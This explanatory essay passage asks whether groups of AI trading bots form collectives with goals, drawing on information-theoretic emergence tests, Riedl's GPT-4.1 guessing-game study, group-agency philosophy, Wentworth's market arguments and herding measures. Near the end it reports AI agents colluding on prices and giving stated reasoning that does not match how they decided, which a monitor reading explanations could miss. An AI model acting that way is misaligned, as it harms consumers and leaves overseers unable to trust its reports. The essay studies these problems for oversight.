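Riedl and Rosas count a system as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters. A hundred clones that sell together don't meet this standard, no matter how far the price falls, because their behavior is redundant. That redundancy doesn't show why they sold together, since tightly coupled bots and bots reacting to the same headline can both look like clones.

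The division depends on a disputed definition. An investigator can measure how much A reveals, how much B reveals and how much they reveal together, but three measurements can't determine four parts (redundant, unique to A, unique to B, and synergistic). One part therefore needs its own definition, and a common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts that A and B reveal individually.

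The common way of measuring redundancy can show synergy between bots that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose bot A's current action reveals A's next action, and bot B's reveals B's. Each provides 1 bit about the pair's next actions, and together they provide 2. The measure counts 1 bit as redundant, although the bots reveal different things. That leaves no unique information, so the other bit has to count as synergy. A positive score is therefore weak evidence of a collective unless it is higher than the score for the same bots with any link between them broken.

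The number of parts grows so fast as bots are added that Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation impractical for six or more sources. In a real market, investigators would have to analyze pairs or small groups of bots, or use summary measures.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied such tests to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there were, so they could affect one another only through this shared feedback, much as trading bots do through a price.

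This task is difficult when all the agents react identically. If the target is 500 and all ten agents guess 60, the total is 600. If they all then drop to 40, the total is 400. The group does better if some agents adjust while others keep their guesses the same.

One of Riedl's tests measures how much information the group's current error gives about its next error, then subtracts the information that each agent's current guess gives about it. A positive result means the group's error predicts more than the separate guesses do. To see what chance would produce, Riedl mixed up the agents' identities or shifted their histories in time. A time shift preserves each agent's habits but breaks the alignment between agents. The same check would work on trading bots. If two bots still appear linked after one bot's orders are moved to another day, the link probably comes from habits such as trading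 at the open.

Across 600 groups, the combined evidence for emergence was very strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶). But only about 3.5% of the groups showed significant emergence on their own at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. Hundreds of repetitions can reveal a tendency that can't be detected in one group, but a regulator investigating a crash has only one market. Riedl also found more synergy between pairs of agents in the original data than in the shuffled data.

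The instructions changed how the groups coordinated. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a personality, and some received a personality and a request to think about what the others might do. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had received that request. Three agents predicted little more than the best pair among them, so Riedl concludes that the agents had mostly aligned with the shared signal. The groups that received the request were still not significantly more likely to find the number.

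Riedl warns that synergy is not evidence of sophisticated thinking or consciousness, since much simpler systems also produce it. These tests also don't show that a group wants anything.

### What counts as the group's own behaviour?

In the weakest sense, a collective is a group of bots that shows a pattern no member shows alone. An investigator can check for such a pattern by running each bot by itself. The locked pair of market makers qualifies because neither would keep buying and selling the same contracts without the other. The bookselling bots on Amazon also qualify.

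A harder test of a collective is whether its pattern survives when its members are replaced. Replacing a bot with a copy proves little, because the copy follows the same rule. It is better to bring in a bot that behaves differently and check whether the group changes its behavior. Saxena and colleagues did something like this when they put one calm language model among five that always formed bubbles, and the calm model ended up following the trend. But five of the six participants had stayed the same, and a full test would replace them one by one until none of the originals was left.

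In the strongest sense, a collective has a goal that it pursues even when something disturbs it. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish such goals from abilities. Building a mound is an ability of a termite colony, since no termite can do it alone. The colony also has a goal, in their sense, if assuming that it aims to build a mound helps predict its behavior. Their hypothetical AI example is a set of moderation bots on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, although each bot's task is only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content.

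Simple robots modelled on termites have built structures without central control. But in early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents and called the subject necessarily speculative.

A price can return to fundamental value after a disturbance without the bots sharing a goal, just as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A stronger test is to block the group's usual way of reaching an outcome and see whether it finds another. Suppose coordinated speculators keep their profits high by watching the price, and the exchange starts publishing prices late. If they restored their profits by watching trading volume instead, a shared goal would be a more plausible explanation. When Dou and colleagues trained their speculators without the previous price, the extra profits disappeared, but those programs had no other way to monitor each other,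 so the result doesn't show whether they would have used one.

### Groups that are agents

Some groups seem to have goals of their own. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit to argue that companies, courts and states can be agents. In this account, an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on the world accordingly. Economists explain a company's behavior by assuming that it pursues profit, and political scientists explain states similarly. List argues that if such an explanation is indispensable, we have a provisional reason to believe that the group really is an agent.

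This standard excludes most crowds. For example, treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing about them. List also excludes many groups that cooperate, such as workers on strike, because their members still act as individuals, even if they share an intention.

A trading firm can easily qualify as a collective, with its bots as part of how it acts. Rival firms' bots in the same market are much weaker candidates, because they have no common procedure for forming a view or choosing a goal, and their separate rules usually explain what they do together. The two locked market makers are a clear example, since their order rules and the late confirmations are enough to predict every trade, and assuming that the pair wants to keep trading would not improve the prediction.

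A sceptic can argue that any pattern in a market could arise without a shared goal. The crowd on the Millennium Bridge made it sway without wanting to, and prices can crash without a group that wants them to fall. That seems the right starting point, but outsiders can't see the rules inside rival bots. List compares the case for group agency with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, under which something is an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts what it does. A group of bots might pass this test for an observer who sees only their trades but fail it for one who has their code. In that case, it seems better to call the group's goal a useful shorthand until someone can inspect the programs.

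### Can a whole market have preferences?

Economists often describe an agent by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that a market generally has no such function, even if every trader in it does, because what the market will accept depends on which traders hold the wealth.

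Suppose a market contains 90 shares and 90 bonds. Bot A gives shares twice the weight it gives bonds, and bot B does the reverse. If A owns nearly everything, an outsider can swap a share for one of the market's bonds. If B owns nearly everything, only the opposite swap is possible. The totals are the same in both cases, so no single ranking of total holdings can explain which swap is accepted in each. A few bad days for A could move the market from the first case to the second without any bot changing its rule.

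Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, objects that the market might have preferences about who owns what, not only about the totals. In Soares's telling, Wentworth replies that the traders would still turn down offers that could benefit them all. Suppose one offer takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice refuses the first offer and Bob refuses the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would end up where he started. Soares answers that sensible traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers.

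Wentworth largely accepted this. *Why Not Subagents* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that traders who can sign contracts will tend to agree on terms that make the group act as if it had one utility function. The argument is informal and gets more complicated if the traders expect different offers in future.

Trading bots on an anonymous exchange can't normally sign contracts with one another, so Wentworth's original picture probably fits them better. Coordinated speculators come somewhat closer to a single agent because, even without a contract, each gives up quick gains that would cost the others more than it would make.

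### The missing records

Investigators have had little chance to use these tests on real AI traders. Ren and colleagues found no study documenting coordination between AI agents at different firms in a live market. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations or from teams of agents within one system.

Measures of herding have existed for decades, but none of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed applies them to live trading by AI agents. One, named after the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, compares the share of traders buying a stock with the share buying across all stocks, then subtracts the gap that chance would produce. If eight of ten agents buy one stock and half of all trades are purchases, the gap is 0.30. Chance would produce an average gap of about 0.12, which leaves 0.18. That result would show that the agents had bought together, but not whether they had affected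 one another.

Public contests in which language models trade cryptocurrency could provide a first test, because anyone can check the trades on a blockchain, a public ledger. Ren and colleagues suggest measuring herding in these contests. But small accounts in a large market barely move the price, so the contests are better suited to finding shared reactions than feedback loops.

Investigators also can't rely on the agents' own explanations. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which the model that colluded most stated its intention openly, but its stated reasoning didn't match how it reached its decisions. The model whose stated reasoning best matched how it reached its decisions still charged more than the competitive price. A monitor that only read the explanations could have missed this.

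Regulators can already trace orders to the firms that sent them. To distinguish coupling from reactions to the same news, they would also need to know which program and model version produced each order, what information it had received and when. They would need these records from several firms at once, with clocks that agree closely enough to show which bot acted first. To test for coupling by removing a bot, they would also need working copies of the programs. Ren and colleagues found no study that keeps everything needed to reconstruct even one agent's decision.
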